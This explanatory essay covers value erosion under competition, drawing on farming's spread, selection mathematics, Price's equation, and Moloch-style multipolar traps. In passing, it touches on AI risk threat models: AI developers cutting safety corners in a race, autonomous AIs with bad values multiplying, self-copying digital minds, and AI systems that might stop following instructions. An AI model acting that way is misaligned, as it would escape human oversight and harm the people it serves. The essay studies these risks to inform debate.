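# Greedy Optimisation Patterns and the Erosion of Human Values

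## What are greedy patterns, and what would it mean for values to erode?

A greedy pattern is a policy, organisation, idea or agent that tends to expand its own influence, such as a company that puts all its income back into growth. Other things being equal, that company will end up bigger than a rival that spends part of its income on long holidays for its staff. If such patterns keep winning, holidays and much else that people care about may slowly have less influence on how the world goes, because competition favours whoever gives them up. This is called value erosion. People who write about artificial intelligence introduced both terms in 2019, but the standard historical example is the spread of farming, which began roughly 12,000 years ago.

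### How farmers displaced foragers

Foragers need a lot of land, because people can't eat most of what grows on it. Farming raises the density of edible species, so the same land feeds many more people. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025), which models the arrival of farming in Europe, sets the foragers' initial population density at a twentieth of the farmers'.

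The extra people do not seem to have lived better. Bowles (2011), in *The cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that foragers got about 50 percent more calories from an hour of work than farmers did. Skeletons also suggest that farmers were less healthy. A systematic review described in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found evidence of falling stature in 14 analyses, covering populations from the Americas to Asia. Bowles cautioned in New Scientist (2011) that the farmers' poor health may have come from living close to one another and to their animals, rather than from a worse way of getting food.

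In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer (2024) draw on earlier work to explain why farming replaced foraging. At low population density, foraging gives a better return. As the population grows, each additional forager brings home less, while each additional farmer gets about the same return as the last, as long as there is spare land to clear. Past some density, it makes sense for foragers to farm a little on the side. They can still go back at this stage, and some did. But settled families can have more children than nomadic ones, and children can do useful work in the fields. Once a population is larger than the surrounding wild land could feed, it can no longer return to foraging without shrinking. Dense farming groups then tended to spread into land that foragers occupied thinly.

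In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that the spread of farming shows competition settling the course of history without anyone's consent. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win, and the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to make such a decision together, and if they had, most of them would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life.

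Assadi offers this only as a plausible interpretation, and archaeologists dispute several parts of the history. They don't agree on why farming began. In *Let's go fishing*, Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues (2021) describe rival accounts in which people took up farming because they were hungry, because they sought status, or after generations of experimenting with plants in food-rich places under no particular pressure. They also describe a long process with many stable stopping points, noting that a quarter of the 1,290 societies in their ethnographic sample had mixed economies. Most of this need not undermine Assadi's argument, because it concerns how farming spread rather than how it started.

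European evidence on the spread of farming has moved towards Assadi's account. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* recounts how scholars long argued over whether farmers migrated into Europe or local foragers copied their neighbours, until ancient DNA shifted the debate decisively towards migration. LaPolice and colleagues fitted their simulations to ancestry estimates from 618 Neolithic individuals and concluded that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any given year. But the simulated farmers take over the continent without war, just by moving, having children and competing for local resources, so displacement may have needed less conquest than Assadi's account implies.

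The health costs of farming were less uniform than the popular version suggests. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* cites a growing body of research finding that foragers and farmers differed less sharply in many regions. The claim about what Stone Age people would have chosen is also a guess, though a reasonable one. The example does establish fairly well that a way of life can take over a continent by supporting more people, whether or not it makes them better off.

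### Where the terms come from

Farming spread under optimisation pressure, which exists whenever a process repeatedly favours whatever scores higher on some criterion. The pressure can come from a designer, a market, a training algorithm or natural selection. In the case of farming, nobody chose the criterion, which was something like the number of people a territory could support.

The word "greedy" comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay on how advanced AI might go wrong. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied it to patterns that try to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. A pattern can be greedy in this sense without having motives, as a chain letter is. Once greedy patterns appear, they tend to gain influence, and they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or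 deliberate suppression holds them back. The essay bases two stories of failure on this idea and on a related worry about measurable goals.

In Christiano's account, competition is a possible check on greedy patterns, because a growth-obsessed firm stays small if its rivals are equally intent on growth. But competition only limits any one greedy pattern, and it doesn't protect the firm that wanted to give its staff long holidays. This second problem worried Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts from a race to build advanced AI, in which developers have an incentive to cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. The same reasoning applies to anything people value that trades off against performance in an intense contest, since the contestants have a reason to sacrifice it. Dafoe's contemporary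 examples are privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic markets. For the last of these, Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter with the same main title, cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for Congress, which claimed that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Dafoe argues that, in the long run, competition could also change who the competitors are, as countries, companies or autonomous AIs with bad values multiply at the expense of the rest. Dafoe calls all this value erosion. The EA Forum's *Value erosion* entry lists a text by Dafoe with the same title, dated July 2019, four months after Christiano's essay.

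Farming in Europe mostly shows replacement, with one population growing at another's expense. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described a clearer case of people giving something up under pressure. Under the Tokugawa regime, Japan turned away from firearms. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until, in Dafoe's telling, the country had lost the technology. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American naval officer Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within a couple of decades Japan was importing all the knowledge it could about Western industry. The Japanese had made a real choice, but it held only as long as stronger outsiders left them alone.

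Many historians and sociologists of technology resist this way of talking. When they study particular inventions closely, they find people with ideas and interests making decisions, and no impersonal force. Dafoe answers that war is rare on the timescale of a single decision but ubiquitous over centuries, and that people act on the threat of war long before it arrives. He concedes that this creates a methodological problem. If leaders have absorbed the threat so thoroughly that they pursue military greatness for its own sake, a historian could equally well say that ideology is driving them.

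This might lead to what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors pushes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The definition deliberately excludes compromises that leave every party a bit dissatisfied, since the parties agreed to them, and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, as a society might set up markets or elections. It also leaves open whether the result is bad. Assadi reserves "value erosion" for competition that permanently and drastically curtails what humanity could have achieved. Dafoe's examples fall far short of that standard, and a loss of privacy could be a genuine case of erosion without coming close to it.

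### Losing a job and losing influence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. People often conflate these when they hear the worry about AI and competition as a worry about jobs. Suppose parents hire a security guard to protect their children at night. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' love for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. The parents' values have not lost out just because someone else does the guarding.

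For most workers today the three sit close together, since they work on their own behalf and largely for their own welfare. Advanced AI could separate them. Carlsmith expects that machines will eventually do almost any job more efficiently than a biological human can. But each person might still have an AI system that earned money, made deals and provided protection for them, then handed over the proceeds to spend on whatever they cared about. Human labour would then have no market value, but human values would still shape a large share of what happened. Carlsmith finds this scenario strange in many ways, and it assumes a great deal, above all that the AI systems keep following instructions. It shows that people could lose their economic role without losing their influence, so the claim that they would lose both needs a separate argument about influence.

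A common objection to the idea of value erosion is that centuries of technological and military competition have, on the whole, been good for people. Dafoe replies in his handbook chapter that life did not obviously improve after the adoption of farming, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human work more productive and states came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, and governments need their citizens less, the trend could reverse. In Carlsmith's terms, labour has helped to protect the influence of workers' values. Without it, their values would not automatically lose that influence, but others would have one less reason to respect it.

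The distinction also shows that erosion can affect either the things people value or the values themselves. People who give up privacy to keep up with competitors may value it as much as ever but have less of it. Assadi imagines a case where values change, in which digital minds that can copy and modify themselves evolve under competition to be better workers, with more focus, more joy in the job or more fear of falling short. After enough of this, even if somebody stopped the competition and let everyone choose freely, competition would already have shaped the minds making the choices.

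### Erosion, catastrophe and ordinary change

Erosion differs from extinction because civilisation carries on, and may be larger and richer than any before it. Their causes overlap, since failures of cooperation also contribute to the risk of nuclear war. Assadi separates the two by defining an evolutionary future as what uncontrolled competition might bring if humanity does not die out first.

Erosion also differs from the familiar picture in which one powerful AI system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, since that event would have a clear culprit and date. Dafoe compares the risks of AI to those of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change without any one person or group being clearly to blame. Because erosion is slow, people may have more chance to notice it and coordinate, but Dafoe adds that they may never pay it enough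 attention for the same reason. The distinction isn't sharp, because influence that has accumulated gradually can still change hands suddenly, as it does at the end of one of Christiano's two stories.

Erosion could end in lock-in, where some set of values or institutions stays in control for a very long time. Assadi suggests that if technology one day stops advancing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. But lock-in can also happen without erosion, for instance if a world government fixes its founders' values in place. Someone might even use lock-in to stop erosion. It is also possible that erosion continues forever and never leads to lock-in.

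Erosion is hardest to distinguish from value change that people endorse on reflection. Values have always changed, and few people today would want to restore those of a thousand years ago. Assadi's test compares what happened with what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand. It describes who was in control well enough, but it gives odd results as a test of loss. It would count abolition as a loss, for example, in the many societies where slaveholders were dominant actors, because they would not have chosen it.

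Knowing whether a change came from argument and experience or from competitive advantage helps only a little in deciding whether it is erosion, because a value can be both advantageous and worth having. If Dafoe is right about the industrial era, liberty spread partly because free and educated workers were more productive, and hardly anyone regards that as a loss. It matters more whether people would accept the change if they understood it well, including how it came about, but philosophers disagree about how to answer that. There may be moral facts on which informed people would converge, or people's existing values might converge if everyone thought them through carefully. Assadi discusses both possibilities and grants that, without such facts, different starting points or different ways of thinking values through might lead to different results. Some changes will then count as erosion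 to one reasonable person and as progress to another.

### Whose values?

"Human values" covers many commitments that often conflict. Assadi gives the example of a socialist and a conservative who each want to benefit the public by handing out political literature. Printing in bulk might save them both money, but they still will not work together. Anyone who claims that competition is eroding human values therefore has to specify which values they mean and whose they are.

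Writers on the subject tend to use the same few examples of values that could erode: consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and care for the weak. Not everyone would rank these highest, and some would add others, such as religious devotion. These examples recur because each seems to use resources that a single-minded competitor could save. A firm can cut leisure, for instance, and an army can abandon its wounded. Consciousness is the strangest example. The worry is that minds built for economic work might do it just as well without experiencing anything.

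Other things that people value should survive competition, since ingenuity, hard work and loyalty within a group all help competitors win. Assadi accepts that what is good and what wins may be somewhat related, since the present world contains many good things and is largely the product of evolution. But fitness and desirability are different properties, and Assadi sees no reason to expect them to correlate perfectly. If the best possible futures are many times better than the merely good ones, even a modest gap between fitness and desirability could make the future much worse than it might have been.

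## How does selection let one pattern crowd out the others?

A way of life that grows slightly faster than others can take over a population without defeating anyone, as long as the difference lasts. This is selection, in which a population's make-up changes because some heritable variants grow or survive better than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they do. While all three hold, the population will change.

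Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, noted that selection doesn't require genes. Children could take after their parents through upbringing, and the "individuals" could be whole populations. A company can arguably meet the conditions without having offspring, if growth counts as reproduction and running much the same way from one year to the next counts as inheritance.

The conditions are a guide with exceptions, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. One type can displace another by having the same number of offspring sooner. A population can also meet every condition and still remain at a stable mix of types. Predicting the outcome requires knowing the types' actual growth rates.

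### The replicator equation

The most widely used formula for this is the replicator equation, which Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, write as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, $dx_i/dt$ is the rate at which that share changes, and $f_i$ is the type's growth rate. The population's average growth rate, $\bar{f}$, weights each type by its share. A type therefore loses share whenever it grows more slowly than average, even if its numbers are growing. Because of the $x_i$ in front, a very rare type can add only a little share each year, however fast it grows.

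Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its income on things it loves, so it grows at 4%. Average growth is 4.5%, so under the equation the slower group's share of total wealth changes by 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.045), or −0.0025, in the first year. Hardly anyone would notice a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point. But roughly every 72 years, the slower group's wealth halves relative to the other group's. Its share is about 28% after 100 years and 0.8% after 500.

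The initial share of the group that reinvests everything matters less than the gap in growth rates. Starting from 1% of total wealth, that group would reach half in about 480 years. But if the two groups started with equal wealth and the slower one grew at 4.9% instead of 4%, it would still have 38% after 500 years. A value that slows growth only slightly can therefore take centuries or millennia to disappear, and much can happen in that time.

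The slower group also gets richer in this example. It ends up with more than 300 million times its original wealth, though no real economy could grow that much. Bostrom (2004) explains in *The Future of Human Evolution* that an "outcompeted" type may either run out of resources and die out, or survive indefinitely as a steadily shrinking share of the whole. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster if the fast growers used up resources that others would have put to better use. That seems right if resources are limited, or if influence depends on relative wealth, as when two groups bid for the same land. If neither is true, a shrinking share might not matter much.

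### Costs that compound

Now suppose the second group gives up a tenth of its wealth once, say to build a cathedral, and afterwards grows at 5% like its rival. It then has 0.9 units of wealth for every 1 that its rival has, and its share of their combined wealth stays at about 47%.

A fixed annual bill works in much the same way. If the group starts with $100 million and spends $1 million every year looking after its cathedral, the long-run effect is the same as losing $20 million at the start, because $20 million invested at 5% would pay the bill. Its share settles at about 44%. In the first year this group spends as much as the group that gives up a fifth of its income, but its spending doesn't rise as it gets richer.

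Selection drives out a value only if the resources spent on it grow along with whoever holds it, which lowers the holder's growth rate. Long holidays are at risk because a firm has to give them to each new employee, while a single monument is fairly safe because it doesn't have to grow with the group that builds it.

This lesson holds only if a group's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. If being bigger makes groups grow faster, for instance by letting them buy more cheaply or win more wars, a group that gives up a tenth of its wealth at the start may fall behind and never recover. Tarnita and Traulsen describe games with this property, in which each type does best among its own kind and the winner depends on which type was common enough at the start.

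### When success undermines itself

An advantage can also shrink as the type that has it becomes more common. For example, the group that reinvests everything might sell to customers who care only about price, and gradually run out of them. It still grows one percentage point faster when the two groups are equal in size, but its growth advantage falls steadily as its share rises, reaching zero at 75% and reversing beyond that. The slower group's share then declines towards 25% and stays there. If bad luck pushed it below 25%, the group would grow faster than its rival until it recovered.

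| Cost to the slower group | Share after 100 years | Share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of its income every year | 28% | 0.8% |
| A tenth of its wealth, once | 47% | 47% |
| A fixed annual bill, at first 1% of its wealth | 44% | 44% |
| One point of growth, shrinking to nothing as the rival reaches 75% | 35% | 25% |

In frequency-dependent selection, how well a type does depends on how common it is. Lewontin points out that without this dependence, two types that breed true cannot coexist in a stable mix, and one of them will disappear.

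John Maynard Smith and George Price published the standard example, the Hawk-Dove game, in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes it. Two animals meet over a resource worth $V$. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, and an injury reduces an animal's payoff by $C$, which is more than $V$. Doves retreat from Hawks and share with other Doves. Two Hawks therefore get $(V-C)/2$ each on average, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets $V$ while the Dove gets nothing, and two Doves get $V/2$ each.

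If a fraction $p$ of the population are Hawks, then the average Hawk does better than the average Dove by

$$\left[p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)V\right] - (1-p)\frac{V}{2} = \frac{V - pC}{2}$$

Hawks do better than Doves when $p$, the Hawks' share of the population, is below $V/C$, and worse when it is above. While Hawks are rare they mostly meet Doves, but once they are common they mostly injure one another. If the resource is worth 2 ($V$) and an injury subtracts 10 ($C$), the population settles at 20% Hawks.

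Doves survive, but they are worse off than they were without Hawks. In a population of only Doves, each gets 1 per encounter, while at the stable mix everyone averages 0.8. The effect also protects a value only if that value becomes more useful as it becomes rarer. This is plausible for handmade furniture, which may fetch a higher price when few people make it. It is much less plausible for leisure or care of the weak.

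The replicator equation is normally applied on the assumption that types would grow at the same rate if they didn't interact. Tarnita and Traulsen find that where space is limited and this assumption fails, the equation can predict the wrong winner. In one of their examples, a type that exploits another drives it extinct when both have the same underlying growth rate, but the two coexist if the exploited type's rate is one and a half times as high. A community that does badly in every encounter with its neighbours might therefore survive if it does well enough on its own.

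### Replacement and conversion

So far each group has kept its habits, and only the groups' sizes have changed. In practice, people also change their habits. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates these two kinds of change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

The left side is the change in the average value of some trait $z$ across the population. On the right, $z_i$ is the trait's value in carrier $i$, such as a person or a firm. The carrier's relative growth, $w_i$, is its later share of the population divided by its earlier share. $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the trait between the carrier and its descendants, or in the same carrier at a later date. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when carriers with more of the trait grow less. E is an average over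 the carriers, weighted by their earlier shares. Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the average the transmission term.

Suppose two firms are the same size, and one gives its workers six weeks' holiday while the other gives two, so the average worker gets four. Over a decade the generous firm's share of the workforce falls from 50% to 40%, so its relative growth is 0.8 and its rival's is 1.2. The selection term is (0.5 × 0.8 × 6) + (0.5 × 1.2 × 2) − 4, or −0.4 weeks. If the generous firm also cuts its holidays to five weeks to keep up, the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1), or another −0.4 weeks. The average worker ends up with 3.2 weeks, and replacement and conversion each cause half of the loss.

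Conversion can also work against selection. Suppose the generous firm changes nothing, but workers at its rival win an extra week. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 1.2 × 1, or +0.6, and the average holiday rises to 4.2 weeks even though the generous firm shrinks relative to its rival.

Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because it shows that a trend alone doesn't reveal its cause. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, illustrates this with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. In one version, simple songs attract more learners. In another, learners pick their teachers at random but forget some of the details. In a third, elaborate songs attract more learners, but forgetting has a stronger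 effect. Songs become simpler in all three, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection favours elaborate songs in the last. Someone who sees a value declining could likewise be wrong to blame competition between its carriers.

In these terms, farming spread through Europe mostly by replacement, while Japan's return to modern weapons was conversion. Conversion can still work like selection. Suppose each manager compares results with a randomly chosen competitor and, if the competitor did better, copies its policy with a probability proportional to the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that this rule produces the replicator equation. Long holidays could then disappear from an industry even if no firm shrank. The whole loss appears in the transmission term if the carriers are firms, and in the selection term if the carriers are the policies themselves,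 which spread from firm to firm.

Which pattern spreads depends heavily on what people compare. Managers who copy the most profitable firm will tend to drop long holidays if these cost money, while those who copy the firm with the happiest staff may adopt them. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson distinguish such "agentic" forces from blind natural selection in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, and consider them quite important in how cultures change.

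### What weakens selection

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that selection on culture is strong only when there is enough variety and selection pressure, relative to how fast the environment changes and how much cultures drift by themselves. Hanson wants these conditions to hold because he credits cultural selection with humanity's progress. People who worry about value erosion have some reason to hope the conditions don't hold, though values can also be lost through drift when selection is weak.

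Companies most obviously struggle to meet the condition of inheritance. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, points out that much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be divided between its spin-offs. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can persist through the 768 generations it needs to spread. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate for more than about four generations. Yudkowsky concludes that the complex features of companies come from human intelligence, and that bankruptcy adds only a little extra filtering.

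A commenter on the essay replied that selection can matter without producing anything complex. If one type of space coloniser uses up resources faster than the rest, it could dominate the frontier even if it never improves. This case seems more relevant to value erosion, which needs only a change in the shares of types that already exist. A company can also crowd out others by growing, without making accurate copies of itself, as long as it stays greedy.

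Even so, imperfect inheritance can protect a value. In the example of groups that grow at 5% and 4%, suppose 1% of each group's wealth passes each year to people with the other group's habits, perhaps because heirs disagree with their parents. The share of total wealth held by people with the slower group's habits then settles at just under 40% instead of falling to zero. If only 0.1% changes hands each year, it settles at about 9%. This protection depends on people moving in both directions, and if heirs only ever became greedier, the slower group's habits would disappear faster.

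Unreliable copying can even favour a less fit type. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes a biological model in which a less fit type outcompetes a very fit one because its mutants do nearly as well as it does, while most of the fitter type's mutants do badly. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this effect, called "survival of the flattest". Harris also shows that fitness need not rise among AI systems that design their own successors.

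Selection is also weak when competition barely rewards a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players on a grid deal only with their neighbours and can either cooperate with them or exploit them. Each player scores 1.1 when both cooperate, and exploiting a cooperator always earns more. When exploitation earns 2.8, exploiters fill the grid within six generations. When it earns 1.2, both kinds survive. The grid matters too, because even a small advantage would let exploiters take over a population where everyone mixed freely.

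Slack, meaning resources beyond what survival in a competition requires, keeps losers alive, but it stops selection only if nobody uses it to grow. Lewontin notes that even when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they could possibly eat, the strain that divides faster will become a larger part of the mixture. Both groups in the growth example have slack throughout, yet one ends up with 0.8% of the wealth. Assadi adds that slack may be temporary. If there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back towards subsistence.

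Assadi accepts that choice and imitation may matter more than selection in the modern world. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they lose money and working hours to pollution from fossil fuels. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But Assadi also suggests that selection may matter less partly because technology changes too quickly. A practice that is advantageous at one level of technology doesn't have time to displace the others before the next level arrives. If change slowed or stopped, selection might have time to work again.

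The growth example shows how this could mislead people. Suppose a new technology swaps the two groups' growth rates every 50 years. One group's share falls from 50% to 38%, then recovers to 50%, and the cycle repeats. Someone who looked back over five centuries would find no trend and might conclude that growth rates hardly mattered. But if technology stopped changing just as that group began to fall behind, its share would fall below 1% within 500 years.

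Bostrom had made a similar argument about biology. Hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible, for example by donating to every sperm bank, because human desires evolved under different conditions. If technology and society stopped changing, Bostrom expects that people would evolve to want whatever spreads their genes under today's conditions.

Neither argument shows that change will slow down. Fast change may also protect less than Assadi's argument implies, because it only stops selection for particular practices. Suppose the example had a third group that started with the same wealth as the others but had no attachment to any practice and always adopted whichever one currently grows at 5%. After 500 years of reversals, it would own about 85% of the total wealth.

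## Why would competitors destroy something they all want to keep?

Selection works only if some competitors already put less into a value than others do. But competition can also destroy something that every competitor cares about. *Meditations on Moloch*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), gives the best-known account of how this happens. Several competitors want more of something, such as profit, and one of them finds a way to get it by sacrificing something else they all value. That competitor pulls ahead, so the others have to do the same or lose. Once they all have, nobody is ahead any more, and they have lost what they sacrificed.

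This is a multipolar trap. One of Alexander's examples is families competing for houses near good schools. A couple with two incomes can bid more than a couple with one, so in more families both parents take jobs, and prices rise. The families end up in much the same houses but have less time with their children. The economist Robert Frank calls this kind of contest a positional arms race. Alexander takes the name "Moloch" from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it would like it to stop.

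### A thousand fish farms

Alexander took another example from an older critique of libertarianism, republished as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017) with a note that it no longer completely reflected its author's views. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, they each earn $700.

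Let $k$ be the number of other farms that run without filters. A farm earns $700 - k$ with a filter and $999 - k$ without one, because disconnecting the filter saves $300 but the farm's own waste then costs it a dollar.

| Other farms without filters | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $699 |
| 700 | $0 | $299 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

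A farmer gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter, whatever the others do. But each disconnected filter costs the farms a combined $1,000 a month and saves its owner only $300. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they would if everyone had kept their filters. No farmer can fix this alone, because reconnecting would cost him $299 a month. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, here with a thousand players instead of the usual two.

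The farmers in this story choose to pollute, but the lake could end up just as dirty if they refused. Once more than 700 farms have disconnected, any farm that still runs a filter loses money. A farmer who refused to pollute on principle would eventually go bankrupt, and someone less principled could buy the farm. Farmers' choices and the selection of who stays in business both lead to pollution, which makes the trap harder to escape.

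Not all of Alexander's examples work like this. One is an imaginary country with two rules. All citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and they must kill anyone who breaks or criticises either rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys because they fear everyone else. Artir, a blogger who published a long reply to the essay, thinks such a system would collapse. Somebody would complain over dinner, their family would turn out to agree, and the conversation would spread. That seems plausible, because people in this country want to stop as soon as they know others will too. Talking wouldn't solve the problem on the lake, because a farmer who was certain the other 999 would keep their filters could still make an extra $299 by disconnecting.

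### What has held the traps back

If competition always worked like this, people would long ago have lost everything they could sacrifice. Alexander names four restraints that have prevented this and expects technology to weaken them.

One is slack, or surplus resources. Alexander compares the present age to the time just after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor. The first animals to find it have more food than they could want, until the faster breeders multiply and use it up. Humans reproduce slowly, because pregnancy takes nine months and children need years of care. If anyone builds digital minds, they might copy themselves as fast as they could find hardware, and could very quickly use up a surplus that would last humans for centuries.

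Physical limits can also make it unprofitable to treat people worse. Slaves who get no food or sleep do little work. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid their slaves or let them buy their freedom, because complicated work is hard to supervise by force. Stimulants and tracking devices could weaken this restraint, and a machine that needs no rest would remove it. But the restraint may never have been very strong. Moes thought that the harsher slavery of the American South was probably inefficient, while Artir cites Robert Fogel and later economic historians who concluded the opposite. If they are right, slaveholders there could be very cruel and still make money, and it took a war to stop them.

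Markets and elections restrain competitors by making them please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may want to cut every possible cost, but American customers won't buy bad coffee, and Ethiopian workers won't accept terrible conditions if they have somewhere better to go. Alexander stresses that this restraint can easily fail. The plantation might start using a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why, or buy a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people can. It also has little reason to protect anything that neither its workers nor its customers care about, such as a rare bird on its land.

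Finally, people can coordinate. Governments, guilds and religions all make agreements and punish those who break them, as do students who shun classmates for cheating. Technology could make this easier or harder. It helps people communicate and monitor each other, but Alexander worries that people are also building things no authority could stop, such as untraceable markets. They may regret this if someone uses one to sell a bioweapon. The institutions can also fall into traps of their own, because their members compete for votes, jobs and status. Alexander concludes that only a single power that ruled everything and cared about human values could end the danger permanently.

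### Does the race go all the way to the bottom?

Alexander expects each trap to continue until people can find nothing more to sacrifice. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that this depends on what it takes to win. If being very good in one respect makes up for being bad in others, competitors will put everything into the one that helps them most. If they need to be good enough in several respects, they will have to keep some of each.

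Armstrong's example is an election campaign. Suppose a party puts a fraction $a$ of its effort into appearance and the rest into policy. If its votes are proportional to $4a + (1-a)$, it should put all its effort into appearance. But if they are proportional to $a^4(1-a)$, a party that puts no effort into policy gets no votes, and the best split is 80% appearance and 20% policy. Competition pushes parties towards that split and then keeps them there. A party that cut policy from 20% to 10% of its effort would lose about a fifth of its votes.

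This is a good reason to doubt that every value will disappear, but it doesn't show how much will survive. If advertising improved so much that votes became proportional to $a^{19}(1-a)$, the best split would be 95% appearance and 5% policy. One reader objected that whole societies face harsher competition than political parties, because a society that keeps some room for other things may be conquered by one that prepares only for conquest. Armstrong replied that such a ruthlessly efficient society would have to be highly coordinated, which might push it in other directions.

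Armstrong also thinks Alexander underrates information. Journalists could easily publicise a story about poisonous coffee, and technology makes it easier to detect the poison and spread the news. But companies can fight back. Another reader pointed out that the American food industry had successfully lobbied for laws against filming how farms treat their animals.

Artir mainly objects that people are less selfish than Alexander assumes, and suggests that most of the problem goes away if they are 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the lake example, a farmer who disconnects the filter gains $299 and costs the other farms a total of $999. A farmer who values someone else's dollar at five cents, though, would count that harm as only about $50, so disconnecting would still look worthwhile. The farmer would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents each to keep the filter running.

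A little altruism can still help if there are also rules. Deterring the 95% selfish farmer would take a fine of about $250 a month, compared with $299 for a completely selfish one. Farmers who care about each other somewhat are also more likely to agree on a fine, report cheats and pay without a fight. Artir mostly has this combination in mind, and argues that people are good at noticing traps and setting up institutions to get out of them.

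There is a lot of evidence from ordinary life that competitors can cooperate. Artir cites an experiment in which many real prisoners cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, and notes that most such situations happen repeatedly, which gives people more reason to cooperate. Competing companies sometimes merge. In early 2000, PayPal's staff were working 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com when the two firms agreed to a 50-50 merger. Artir also mentions makers of cathode-ray tubes, who formed a cartel to shrink their dying industry in an orderly way. But these agreements only show that competitors can protect what they themselves value, and cartels often do so at their customers' expense.

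Alexander had partly anticipated this reply. A community can solve all its internal problems and still face armies, companies or diseases from places that haven't. Tokugawa Japan's experience with firearms fits this well. Artir accepts that a world of easily copied minds, or a badly designed superintelligence, might be much harder to deal with than today's traps. So the two mostly disagree about how bad things are now. The success of existing institutions is good evidence that people can handle many traps while they have slack and need one another's work, but much weaker evidence of how they would manage without either.

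### When one side doesn't want to stop

Joe Carlsmith thinks Alexander treats two problems as one, though they need different solutions. In the first, competition leaves every party worse off than some alternative they could all have had. Examples include the lake, an arms race between countries that only want to be safe, and a race to settle space in which everyone burns resources they would rather keep. In the second, some parties have an advantage because of what they value, and they may be happy with where the competition is going.

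Suppose instead that the waste in the lake doesn't hurt the fish but kills the herons that nest on the shore. Half the farmers love the herons and run filters, so they earn $700 a month. The other half don't care about the herons and earn $1,000. The heron-lovers can't offer a pact that benefits everyone, because the others would pay $300 a month for something they don't want.

The heron-lovers could keep the herons safe by paying for the others' filters, but they would then earn $400 a month while the others still earned $1,000, doubling the gap between them. If farms grow by reinvesting their profits, the indifferent farmers would gradually take over the lake, and each remaining heron-lover would have to pay for more filters. By the time the heron-lovers owned only 300 of the thousand farms, the filters would take their entire profit. This deal wastes nothing and nobody has a reason to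 break it, but the herons would still lose their protection once the heron-lovers could no longer afford the filters.

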